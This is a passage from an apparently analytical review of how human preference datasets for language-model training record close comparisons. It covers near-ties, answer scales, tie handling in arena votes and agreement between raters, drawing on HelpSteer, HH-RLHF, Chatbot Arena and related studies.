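A fixed cut-off such as 0.8 is also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. On average across models, the mean similarity between responses was above 0.8 for 79 percent of the prompts, which they took as a sign that language models repeat themselves. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of response pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same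 question. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded the cut-off two to three times as often, however, so some repetition remains. Shen and colleagues used a different embedding model from these two studies, so 0.8 may not mean quite the same thing in their work. Still, a developer who discards all pairs above a similarity cut-off may well discard real differences in content.

### One model or two

The most common ways to form a pair are to sample two responses from one model or one from each of two models. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that the average p is exactly 1/2 when both responses come from the same model. The average most likely differs from 1/2 when the models are different.

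An average of 1/2 doesn't make every pair a near-tie. Either sample could turn out to be the good one, so clear wins for the first response balance clear wins for the second. The share of near-ties depends on how much the quality of the responses varies. Suppose that the Bradley–Terry scores of one model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that a better model's scores have the same spread but a mean that is higher by d. If each model supplies one response, the score difference follows

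$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(d,\; 2s^2)$$

When both samples come from one model, d is 0. A pair's p is between 0.45 and 0.55 when Δ is between about −0.2 and 0.2.

| Invented case | s | d | Better model's average win rate | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, varied responses | 1 | 0 | – | 11% |
| One model, uniform responses | 0.5 | 0 | – | 22% |
| Two models, moderately apart | 1 | 1 | 68% | 9% |
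| Two models, far apart | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1% |

Adding a second model that wins 68 percent of the time hardly changes the share of near-ties, because quality varies more between single responses than between the two models' averages. Halving the variation between responses doubles the share of near-ties. Near-ties become rare only when one model is far better. Cai and Li's estimates of average preference range from about 0.7 to 0.99 depending on the two models, which covers both two-model cases in the table.

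Real votes show a similarly weak effect. Tang and colleagues found that the difference between two models' ratings was almost unrelated to how often users declared a draw. Even among the tenth of votes with the largest rating differences, draws were only 4 to 11 percent less likely. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that the platform's operators concentrated votes on models with similar performance because those are the hardest to rank. Given the weak effect of rating differences, that policy probably added few ties.

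Using two different models to generate the responses may not add much variety either. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

### Closer pairs as models improve

*Llama 2* (2023) offers an early sign that better models produce closer pairs. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models but never released them. Annotators wrote a prompt and compared responses from two variants of the model, sampled with different degrees of randomness. They rated the better response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected the data in weekly batches and regularly switched to newer models. The share of "negligibly better/unsure" ratings rose as the models improved, although the text gives no percentages.

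Meta also reported how often its reward models agreed with the annotators at each rating:

| Rating | Helpfulness model on helpfulness data | Safety model on safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The reward models did little better than chance on the closest pairs. Human annotators also agreed with one another less when responses were similar, so the models may not simply have missed differences that people could see.

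The table also gives a minimum for how common close pairs were. Let q be the share of safety test pairs with one of the two lowest ratings. Accuracy was at least 55.3 percent on those pairs and at least 76.3 percent on the rest, so

$$55.3\,q + 76.3\,(1-q) \le 64.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \ge 0.56$$

More than half of the safety test pairs were therefore at best "slightly better".

The effect can be much stronger when a model trains on its own output. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a method in which a language model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them and then trains with DPO on the highest-scoring response against the lowest. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs independently. The gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold, and the responses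 grew more alike. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's output. The model may also have become worse at picking out its best and worst responses, which would shrink the gap in GPT-4o-mini's scores too.

Their remedy was in effect to pair two different models. They took the rejected response from the original model unless the current one had produced something worse, and they included responses from a further-trained version among the candidates for the chosen response. The gap then shrank much less.

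### Choosing the best and worst of many samples

Developers can also widen the gap by sampling many responses from one model and pairing the responses a reward model scores highest and lowest. If the scores are normally distributed, the average gap is 1.13 standard deviations between two random responses and 2.33 between the best and worst of five. When s is 1, pairing the best and worst of five almost eliminates near-ties. But these gaps are in the reward model's scores, and people may judge the responses differently.

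In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) treat the rewards of one model's responses to a prompt as roughly normally distributed. They sampled 200 responses per prompt and trained language models with DPO on pairs from different parts of that distribution. They then measured each model's length-controlled win rate, which is how often an AI judge prefers its answers to a baseline's after a correction for length. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a preferred response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected one two below gave a win rate of 48.18 percent, about 3 points higher than pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest. When the preferred response stayed the same but the rejected one was one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.63 percent.

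*AIR* (2025) also favors moderate gaps. Training on pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 points gave average performance 1.29 points higher than training on closer pairs, and 5.42 points higher than training on pairs further apart. The paper recommends taking one response in each pair from the model being trained and the other from a different source.

Researchers disagree about why a wide gap helps. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that it helps mainly because it tends to come with a better chosen response. When they kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, performance changed little. Xiao and colleagues' two win rates are hard to reconcile with a strong version of that claim, since only the quality of the rejected response changed between them. Pan and colleagues do allow an exception when the chosen and rejected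 responses come from nearly the same distribution, which leaves DPO nothing to learn from. The quality of the rejected response may matter little unless it is close to that of the chosen one.

In one experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on pairs of responses with different numbers of bold sections. It learned to write more sections even when both responses had few. A useful pair may therefore need a clear difference more than an excellent response.

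Selecting extremes also makes reward margins harder to interpret. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyzes pairs in which the chosen response is the best of N candidates. The margins a reward model should learn from these pairs grow with N, and the margin between two particular responses grows faster if the generating model often produces responses that rank between them. So a large margin can reflect how developers selected the pairs rather than a stronger preference.

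*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "gap" in a different sense, to compare how probable the two responses in a pair are under the language model before training. It classifies datasets as low-gap if a strong reward model selected the pairs and as high-gap if a weaker one did, on the grounds that a strong reward model can distinguish similar responses while a weaker one detects only obvious differences. A low-gap dataset in this sense may contain few pairs that people would find close.

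### Human-written responses and forum votes

Some methods pair a human-written response with a model's and count the human one as the winner without asking anyone to compare them. Every such pair looks certain, whatever its actual p. That certainty was already doubtful in 2023, when Meta's researchers examined 180 examples for Llama 2 and found that the model's responses were often competitive with those annotators had written by hand.

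In the self-rewarding experiments, Wang and colleagues tested SPIN, a related method that treats existing answers as chosen and the current model's answers as rejected. After one round, the length-controlled win rate fell from 8.73 to 5.63 percent. The existing answers came from both OpenAssistant's volunteers and UltraFeedback's AI models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pairing human answers with model answers.

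Stanford Human Preferences contains pairs of Reddit comments that reply to the same post, and the comment with the higher score is treated as the preferred one. Older comments have had more time to collect votes, so the dataset includes only pairs in which the newer comment has the higher score. Users can also require a minimum ratio between the scores, which should remove many close calls.

But that ratio isn't a vote share, because Reddit users vote on comments one at a time and many may never read both. Scores of 200 and 100 are also much better evidence of a preference than scores of 4 and 2, even though the ratio is the same.

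Meta's helpfulness reward model correctly predicted 80.0 percent of the Stanford preferences but only 63.2 percent of those in Meta's own helpfulness data. The Stanford pairs may be clearer, but the difference may also come from training, since Meta added public preference data to its training mix. The Stanford pairs are not easy for every model, since Open Assistant's reward model predicted only 55.0 percent of them correctly.

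### Adversarial, synthetic and real prompts

For its safety data, Meta asked annotators to focus on adversarial prompts, which try to provoke a harmful response, but only 18 percent of the resulting pairs contained one safe and one unsafe response. Both responses were safe in 47 percent and both were unsafe in 35 percent. Meta also left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so annotators appear more unanimous in preferring safe responses than they were.

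Overall reward-model accuracy was nearly the same on the safety data (64.5 percent) and the helpfulness data (63.2 percent). But annotators followed different guidelines for the two, and each figure comes from a different reward model, so the comparison is weak evidence about adversarial prompts themselves.

Padmakumar and colleagues' results by dataset are similarly hard to attribute to the source of the prompts, because the reward model had trained on HH-RLHF but not on UltraFeedback, and each result comes from just 25 pairs. The correlation between the reward model and the estimated preferences was 0.974 for HH-RLHF, where annotators wrote the prompts in live chats, and 0.248 for UltraFeedback, which draws on existing collections of instructions, some of them synthetic.

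A fair test of prompt sources would keep the models and raters the same and change only the prompts. Cai and Li came closest to this when they estimated the average preference between the same pairs of models on several prompt datasets. Their estimates varied little across datasets, but two datasets can have the same average preference and very different shares of near-ties.

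## How the answer scale changes the share of ties

Prompts and responses determine how close a comparison is, but the options on the rater's screen determine how much of that closeness reaches the data. Two equally good cover letters can end up as a win for one of them, a "slightly better", a tie or two equal scores. The main public datasets use five kinds of scale:

| Answer scale | Example | What a near-tie looks like | What is missing |
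|---|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | HH-RLHF, as released | A win like any other | How close the choice was |
| Forced choice with strength | HelpSteer2-Preference | "Slightly better", or votes on both sides | Whether the rater saw any difference at all |
| Comparison with a tie option | MultiPref | A declared tie or a slight preference | Which way an undecided rater leaned |
| Separate ratings | UltraFeedback | Equal or nearly equal scores | Differences smaller than one step |
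| Arena vote | Chatbot Arena conversations | "Tie", and perhaps "both are bad" | How clear the wins were |

Some information also disappears between collection and training. HH-RLHF's public files contain a chosen and a rejected response, with no record of whether the labeler hesitated. OpenAI published the labelers' confidence ratings for at least part of Summarize from Feedback, but a developer who converts the file into winners and losers discards them. This kind of conversion can also turn ties into wins. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, found that 12.1 percent of pairs in a popular binary version of UltraFeedback have equal scores, although the file names a preferred response for each.

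### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

HelpSteer2-Preference is the best test of how much the scale matters, because its annotators both rated and compared the same responses. The comparison had no "equal" option, but annotators could answer "neither response is valid" when both were too bad for a winner to mean anything. Wang and colleagues took the three closest preference ratings for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. Their published percentages fit together as follows:

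| | Preference rounds to zero | Consistent preference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal helpfulness scores | 14.6% | 12.2% | 26.8% |
| Unequal helpfulness scores | 7.4% | 65.8% | 73.2% |
| Total | 22.0% | 78.0% | 100% |

The two scales give similar shares of ties, 26.8 percent for ratings and 22.0 percent for direct comparison, but only 14.6 percent of pairs are ties on both. A developer who inferred preferences from the ratings would lose the consistent preferences that annotators showed on 45.5 percent of equally rated pairs, and would name a winner for the 7.4 percent of all pairs on which direct comparison produced none.

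Guessing alone would produce some of those consistent preferences, however. If annotators choose at random which response is "slightly better", three of them all agree 25 percent of the time. With four annotators, at least three agree 62.5 percent of the time, and with five, at least three always do. Keeping only the three closest ratings then drops any dissenting ones. Since each pair went to three to five annotators, the 45.5 percent is an upper estimate of how often annotators share a real preference between responses with equal scores.

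The share of near-ties in HelpSteer2-Preference also depends on the cut-off. It is about 22 percent if near-ties include only pairs whose average rating rounds to zero. Another 33 percent of pairs are rated "slightly better" overall (14.8 percent for the first response and 18.5 percent for the second), and including them raises the share to about 55 percent.

Wang and colleagues dropped pairs whose three closest ratings were more than 2 points apart. In the 22 percent, two annotators said "slightly better" for one response and the third said it for the other, which is the only way the three retained ratings can average near zero on a scale without a zero. In the 33 percent, all three retained ratings favor the same response, and at least two are "slightly better". Both groups are near-ties if the term means a difference that hardly matters to anyone. If it means a p close to 0.5, the 22 percent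 are good candidates, but many of the 33 percent probably are not.

The same scale can produce far fewer ties on other data. Based on the counts in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026), removing zeros cuts the number of training pairs by 22 percent in HelpSteer2-Preference, from 8,677 to 6,766, but by only 5.6 percent in HelpSteer3-Preference, from 38,459 to 36,299. In HelpSteer3-Preference, strong ratings are common for general, science and coding prompts, while multilingual prompts have more hedged ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which handled the first three groups, may have trained its annotators to judge more firmly, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither explanation fits every case, because Scale AI also handled HelpSteer2-Preference, where hedged ratings dominate, and the coding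 prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones.

### What happens when raters may say "none"

HH-RLHF names a winner for every pair, but Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had people judge 720 of its pairs without requiring them to pick a winner. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course, and two annotators judged each pair. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 5 in one task and, at a different time, compared the same responses in another, where they could answer A, B or "none".

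In the comparison task, annotators expressed no preference in 20 percent of judgments and rated one response a little better in another 44 percent. The share of near-ties is therefore 20 or 64 percent, depending on whether slight preferences are included. The spread is similar in HelpSteer2-Preference, at 22 or 55 percent, although those figures count averages rather than individual judgments.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also turned the ratings into preferences by comparing the two scores, so the two formats can be set side by side:

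| Verdicts of the two annotators | From separate ratings | From direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 54% | 59% |
| One has a preference, the other has none | 32% | 22% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% |

Direct comparison produced more identical verdicts than ratings did, but also more contradictions, and kappa was almost the same (0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons). The format mainly changed how annotators disagreed. When a rating scale allows equal scores, a weak difference of opinion often appears as a tie from one annotator and a preference from the other, whereas a direct comparison is more likely to record two opposite preferences.

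The answer format also changed which pairs looked difficult. Disagreement on a pair in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with disagreement in the other. When the same person judged the same pair in both formats, the two verdicts matched 60 percent of the time, about as often as two different people agreed in the comparison task. A developer who filters out "ambiguous" pairs is therefore removing pairs that were ambiguous on a particular scale, and might have removed different ones with another scale.

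In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs with a tie option. The experts' rankings agreed more when they were based on comparisons (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on ratings (0.697). This doesn't contradict Dsouza and Kovatchev's finding about single judgments, because each comparison-based ranking combines hundreds of comparisons, and errors in single comparisons can cancel out.

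### Why two arena tie rates differ

Visitors to Chatbot Arena had four buttons: one for each of the two responses, one for "tie" and one for "both are bad". For Chatbot Arena conversations, Guo and colleagues report a tie share of 29.4 percent, while Lee reports a median tie rate of 11.4 percent.

Most of the gap probably comes from "both are bad" votes. The conversations date from April to June 2023, according to the dataset card for *chatbot_arena_conversations* from LMSYS, the research organization that ran the site. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in the platform's vote log that 19.4 percent of all votes in May 2023 were "both are bad". If Guo and colleagues counted those votes as ties, about 10 percent would remain for ordinary ties, which is close to Lee's figure. This is an inference, since neither paper explains how it treated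 "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena. Lee did discard "both bad" votes in another dataset, BigCodeArena, in which people compare AI-written programs.

The two figures are also calculated differently. The 29.4 percent is a share of all votes, while the 11.4 percent is the median tie rate across 34 pairs of models, each with at least 200 decisive (non-tie) votes. In a typical pair, the stronger model won 82 percent of the decisive votes, and such lopsided pairs have fewer ties. But this can hardly explain the whole gap, because 90 percent of the pairs had a tie rate of 22.9 percent or less. Even among pairs within 10 points of an even record, the median was 21.1 percent.

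Counting "both are bad" as a tie is also a mistake in substance. Chen and colleagues describe a voter who perceives the quality of the two responses as $q_a$ and $q_b$ and has a minimum acceptable quality $r$. The voter rejects both when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

This condition doesn't record the difference in quality between the responses. If one answer to a chemistry question is nonsense and the other is nearly right, a voter may reject both while clearly preferring the second.

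The minimum also rises over time. Chen and colleagues found that, among pairs of models that never changed, the share of "both are bad" votes grew by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. These additional votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ordinary ties stayed the same. A developer who counted "both are bad" votes as ties would see ties becoming more common and might wrongly conclude that the responses were getting closer in quality.

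Other projects score the fourth button ("both bad") in incompatible ways. *CoArena* (2026), a platform for comparing AI agents, stores "both unacceptable" under its own label but scores it as a tie, with half a win for each side. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* scores a tie as 0.5 but "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. Comparing tie rates across arenas therefore requires checking how each one codes this answer.

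### Ties as evidence of closeness

Lee's data suggest that tie rates partly reflect how evenly matched two models are. Across the 34 model pairs, the correlation between the tie rate and the margin (the distance between a model's win rate and 50 percent) was −0.575, so closer pairs tended to have more ties. The margin accounts for about a third of the variation in tie rates. The 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.76 to −0.29.

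Tang and colleagues, who found almost no such relationship, also tested whether draws help a rating system predict later votes. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved accuracy by 0.5 to 3.0 percent on average, depending on the system, while leaving out the same number of random votes made almost no difference. Draws made up 30 to 40 percent of the votes in their data, which suggests that the draws included "both are bad" votes. This may explain the conflict with Lee, because such votes depend on the quality of the better response, which would weaken any link between draws and closeness.

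Anyone who estimates p from votes also has to decide how to handle ties. Lee compared three methods. Suppose two models receive 100 votes: 48 for the first, 32 for the second and 20 ties.

| Treatment of ties | First model's win rate | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 48 of 80, or 60% | 10 points |
| Give half a vote to each side | 58 of 100, or 58% | 8 points |
| Count them against the first model | 48 of 100, or 48% | 2 points |

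Dropping ties always makes a comparison look at least as clear as splitting them does. If the share of ties is $t$ and the margin among decisive votes is $\delta$, splitting the ties reduces the margin to $(1-t)\delta$. Lee's term "pessimistic" for the third method is accurate only when the first model is ahead. If the 48 and 32 votes were reversed, the method would increase the margin from 10 to 18 points.

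In Lee's data, the margin at the 10th percentile fell from 0.133 with ties dropped to 0.105 with ties split and 0.093 with the third method. The number of votes needed to detect a difference roughly doubled from the first method to the last. (Lee's main analysis gives 0.082 for the first of these figures, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the levels.)

How ties are counted matters even more for a single pair of responses. If three raters choose the first response, one chooses the second and six call it a tie, the first response's vote share is 75 percent if the ties are dropped and 60 percent if they are split evenly between the two.

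After dropping ties, Lee still found that 17.6 percent of the model pairs in Chatbot Arena and 41 percent of those in BigCodeArena were within 10 points of even. These are percentages of model pairs, not response pairs, so they can't be compared with the 22 percent for HelpSteer2-Preference.

### Whether reported strength predicts agreement

If "much better" ratings are more reproducible than "slightly better" ones, a single rater's strength rating gives some information about p. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3-Preference, for which NVIDIA released up to three individual ratings per pair. They hid one rating at a time and, when the other two favored the same response, checked whether the hidden rating did too.

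| Average strength of the two visible ratings | Hidden ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher for the strongest evidence than for the weakest, with a 95 percent interval from 2.98 to 4.32. The researchers had set the strength categories and the criteria for success in advance. The difference was similar in a larger part of the dataset, at 4.20 points.

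But the dataset's filter guarantees the two perfect scores. As in HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had already dropped pairs whose three closest ratings were more than 2 points apart. A hidden −1 can occur alongside two ratings of +1 ("slightly better"), a range of 2, but not alongside +1 and +2, a range of 3. The hidden rating could therefore disagree with the visible ones only when both were +1.

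The 96.35 percent is also higher than it would be if each pair counted once. When raters split two to one, hiding a majority rating leaves two ratings that conflict, so that case is excluded. Only the case where the dissenting rating is hidden counts. A split pair therefore adds one failure to the total, while a unanimous pair adds three successes. The published totals imply 118 split pairs. Divided by the 1,390 prompts in the weakest category, they give a disagreement rate of about 8 percent instead of 3.65 percent.

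Khorasani and colleagues caution that the perfect scores don't imply universal agreement and that the test doesn't turn strength ratings into probabilities. The test can't measure how much more reliable strong ratings are in unfiltered data, and the true difference could be much larger than 3.65 points.

A small experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) avoids the filter by asking the same people twice. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. They chose the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9 percent) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6 percent) where they had called it slightly better. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. Meta's researchers saw a similar pattern for Llama 2, where annotators agreed less on similar responses. A slight preference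 can reasonably be treated as weaker evidence than a strong one, but none of these studies supports a particular way to convert the strength of a preference into p.

### For and against forced choice

Wang and colleagues left out an "equal" option so that annotators would look closely at small differences rather than declare a tie to save time. Forced choices can also reveal weak preferences. If 60 percent of raters lean slightly towards one response, enough forced votes will show it, but the lean will be hidden if they all answer "equal". The consistent preferences among equally rated pairs offer some support for this, even after allowing for consistency that would arise by chance.

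The objection to leaving out a tie option is that a rater who sees no difference still has to pick a response, and the guess enters the data as a preference. If the original HH-RLHF crowdworkers were undecided as often as Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators, about a fifth of their choices were guesses, and nobody can identify them from the released files.

Guesses may not split evenly between the two responses either. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, and 3.7 of those points came from "slightly better" ratings. Undecided annotators would produce this pattern if they tended to pick the response they had read last. However, the second response also had the higher helpfulness score more often (39.3 against 33.9 percent), so it may simply have been better.

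Forced choice does the least harm when several people judge each pair and the developers publish every rating, because guesses then tend to show up as split votes. With one rater per pair, a guess looks the same as a preference, and a tie option or a strength rating is the only sign that the choice was close. Even with a tie option, raters will differ in how close a pair must be before they call it a tie.

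## How the choice of raters changes agreement

Public preference datasets use ratings from professional labelers, crowdworkers recruited online and volunteers. Most of their reported agreement rates are between 60 and 80 percent. But these rates come from different people judging different material, so ranking the datasets by agreement is a poor way to tell which one has the clearest comparisons.

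### What the reported rates compare

The comparison also uses two sources outside the main public datasets. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human rankings. The comparisons used to train it are not public. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a project that collected separate verdicts on helpfulness and safety, as PKU-SafeRLHF did.

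| Data | Who was compared | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize from Feedback | Labeler and researcher | Two summaries from one small model, without indifferent answers | 77 ± 2% |
| Summarize from Feedback | Two researchers | The same kind of pairs | 73 ± 4% |
| Summarize from Feedback | Two labelers | Training data | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Two training labelers | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
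| InstructGPT | Two labelers who produced no training data | Not specified separately | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| HH-RLHF | Researcher and crowdworker | About 320 test pairs, without the weakest preferences | About 63% |
| Safe RLHF | Crowdworkers | Helpfulness alone | 69.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Crowdworkers | Safety alone | 66.5% |
| Safe RLHF | Crowdworkers | One overall preference | 61.7% |

Summarize from Feedback and InstructGPT report agreement rates with margins of error rather than item counts. A margin of 4 points around 73 percent corresponds to about 120 independent comparisons if it is a standard error, and about 470 if it is a 95 percent interval.

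HH-RLHF has one of the lowest agreement rates, which Bai and colleagues call poor. But the rate measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, and the crowdworkers may have agreed with one another more often. Bai and colleagues chose crowdworkers for the quality and variety of their conversations, not for how often they agreed with anyone, and did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web addresses, which researchers may have been more likely to notice.

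The HH-RLHF sample was also small and perhaps unrepresentative. With 320 pairs, the 95 percent interval runs from about 58 to 68 percent, and Bai and colleagues' reward model was several points less accurate on these pairs than on the full test set. The dataset leaves out every comparison that crowdworkers gave the weakest available preference strength, so they did not consider these pairs especially close.

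In Summarize from Feedback, by contrast, OpenAI trained labelers to agree with the researchers. It showed new labelers which summary the researchers had preferred and why, kept only those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement, and later fired the lowest performers. The 77 percent is therefore partly a result of selection.

Labelers agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other. The difference could be due to chance, or labelers may have applied the researchers' criteria more consistently than the researchers did. For example, if p were 0.84 for researchers and 0.90 for labelers on every pair, two researchers would agree 73 percent of the time, and a researcher and a labeler would agree 77 percent of the time.

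The choice of pairs can affect agreement as much as the choice of raters. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two varied samples from one model, and about 80 percent on the easiest, between a model's summary and a human-written one. That 15-point range is about as wide as the range in the table. Agreement reached about 95 percent when the researchers discussed the comparisons, but their judgments were then no longer independent.

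One result from Summarize from Feedback gives a clue to the shape of the confidence distribution. On training pairs with enough labels, a single labeler matched the researchers 72 percent of the time, and the most common label among three labelers matched them 77 percent of the time. Together, three labelers and a researcher provide four votes, which is enough to distinguish distributions with the same agreement rate. If everyone came from one pool, the majority of three would match a fourth rater at a rate of

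$$1 - \mathbb{E}[x] - 4\,\mathbb{E}[x^2], \qquad x = p(1-p)$$

With 72 percent agreement between single raters, this gives 78 percent agreement between a single rater and a majority vote if every pair has the same moderate lean, and 75 percent if p follows a beta distribution. If every pair is either certain or a coin flip, it gives 72 percent, because a majority vote on a coin flip is still a coin flip. The observed 77 percent suggests that many pairs had a moderate lean. This evidence is limited because labelers and researchers were not really one pool and the number of pairs is unknown.

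InstructGPT's rates show that screening raters doesn't necessarily raise agreement. OpenAI had screened the training labelers for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and for skill at spotting harmful output. A second group from the same vendors took no screening test, yet its members agreed with one another more often, by nearly 5 percentage points. The two groups may not have judged the same items, so this difference is weak evidence about the effect of screening. The groups' preferences were similar in that both clearly favored InstructGPT over GPT-3.

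What raters are asked also affects agreement. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement among crowdworkers was 5 to 7 points higher when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. This is probably because giving an overall preference requires raters to weigh the two qualities against each other, and people weigh them differently.

Ji and colleagues report that the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF became much more consistent when people and AI annotated jointly. But if annotators see the same AI suggestion before they answer, part of that consistency comes from the suggestion rather than from a shared preference.

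OpenAssistant had several volunteers rank each set of replies independently, but the main text of the paper gives no agreement rate. The project merged the rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs, which accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would create a cycle. If two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the merged order is A, B, C. That order doesn't show that the volunteers split 2–1 over A and B but all preferred A to C.

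### Two vendors, one scale

HelpSteer3-Preference comes closer to a controlled comparison of raters because all its annotators used the same scale, from −3 to +3. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied the annotators for different parts of the dataset. The table includes HelpSteer2-Preference for comparison, and the standard deviation measures how widely the preferences are spread.

| Data | Vendor | Source of prompts | Peak of the ratings | Standard deviation |
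|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | WildChat | Near "better" on both sides | 2.04 |
| STEM | Scale AI | WildChat | Near "better" on both sides | 2.06 |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near "better" on both sides | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near zero | 1.70 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near zero | 1.72 |

WildChat and ShareGPT are collections of real conversations with chatbots. The ShareGPT prompts date from before April 2023, when chatbots were weaker, especially in languages other than English.

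Wang and colleagues suggest that the contrast comes from either firmer training by Scale AI or easier multilingual prompts. The prompts may have been easier because people expected less of chatbots in 2023 and asked simpler questions, which most models could answer about equally well.

The Code part fits only the training explanation and HelpSteer2-Preference fits only the prompt explanation, but neither rules out the other explanation, because coding questions may produce bigger differences between responses than other questions from the same period, and a vendor can change its training between projects.

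The data don't show which explanation is right because vendor and language changed together. Translated's annotators rated none of the English-language parts, and Scale AI's rated none of the Multilingual pairs. The annotators' locations also differed, with about 57 percent of the General annotators in the United States, compared with 6 percent of the Multilingual ones. But location alone probably doesn't explain the contrast, because only 25 percent of the Code annotators were in the United States and their ratings were still firm.

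The explanation matters to anyone who trains on preference strength. If Translated's annotators used milder words for the same differences, their "slightly better" means the same as Scale AI's "better", and a developer could rescale the ratings. If the responses were closer in quality, rescaling would exaggerate small differences. Having both vendors rate a few hundred of the same pairs would help show which explanation is right.

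The weighted kappas, 0.896 for General and 0.857 for Multilingual, don't help much. Kappa tends to be lower when ratings are less spread out, whatever the reason. Wang and colleagues also calculated them after dropping pairs whose three closest ratings were more than 2 points apart.

That filter almost guarantees a high kappa. If three people picked among the six ratings at random, only 28 percent of pairs would pass it, but kappa on those pairs would be about 0.83. HelpSteer2-Preference has a kappa of 0.878 after similar filtering, while Zhang and colleagues obtained 0.389 from unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings. Their figure is based on differences between separate scores rather than direct comparisons, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

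HelpSteer3's instructions could also have created agreement where there was no preference, because they told annotators who considered two responses tied to rate the shorter one slightly better. If three annotators see no difference and all follow this rule, the pair gets a unanimous vote. A developer who estimated p from that vote would mistake a tie-breaking rule for a shared preference. OpenAssistant's guidelines, by contrast, told volunteers not to rank replies by length.

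### How often preferences diverge

Zhang and colleagues measured how common diverging preferences are, counting pairs in which raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, they treated a 1-point gap between helpfulness scores as a slight preference and a gap of 2 or more as a significant one.

By this rule, preferences diverge on 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's. The weighted kappas mentioned earlier also indicate less agreement in MultiPref (0.268) than in HelpSteer2 (0.389).

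The order reverses if a pair counts as diverging only when each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The shares are then 11 percent for MultiPref and 15 percent for HelpSteer2. In most of the MultiPref pairs that diverge under the looser definition, annotators on at least one side had only a slight preference.

Agreement also depends on how the developers collected the data. MultiPref had four annotators per pair, recruited through Prolific, while HelpSteer2 had three to five from Scale AI. The more people rate a pair, the more likely it is that someone dissents. If each rater has an 80 percent chance of choosing the more popular response, at least one dissents 48 percent of the time with three raters and 67 percent with five. When raters score each response separately, they can also give both the same score, which can hide a weak preference for the less popular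 response.

To find out why preferences diverged, Zhang and colleagues developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check how well they agreed. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to about 160 percent.

| Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
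| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
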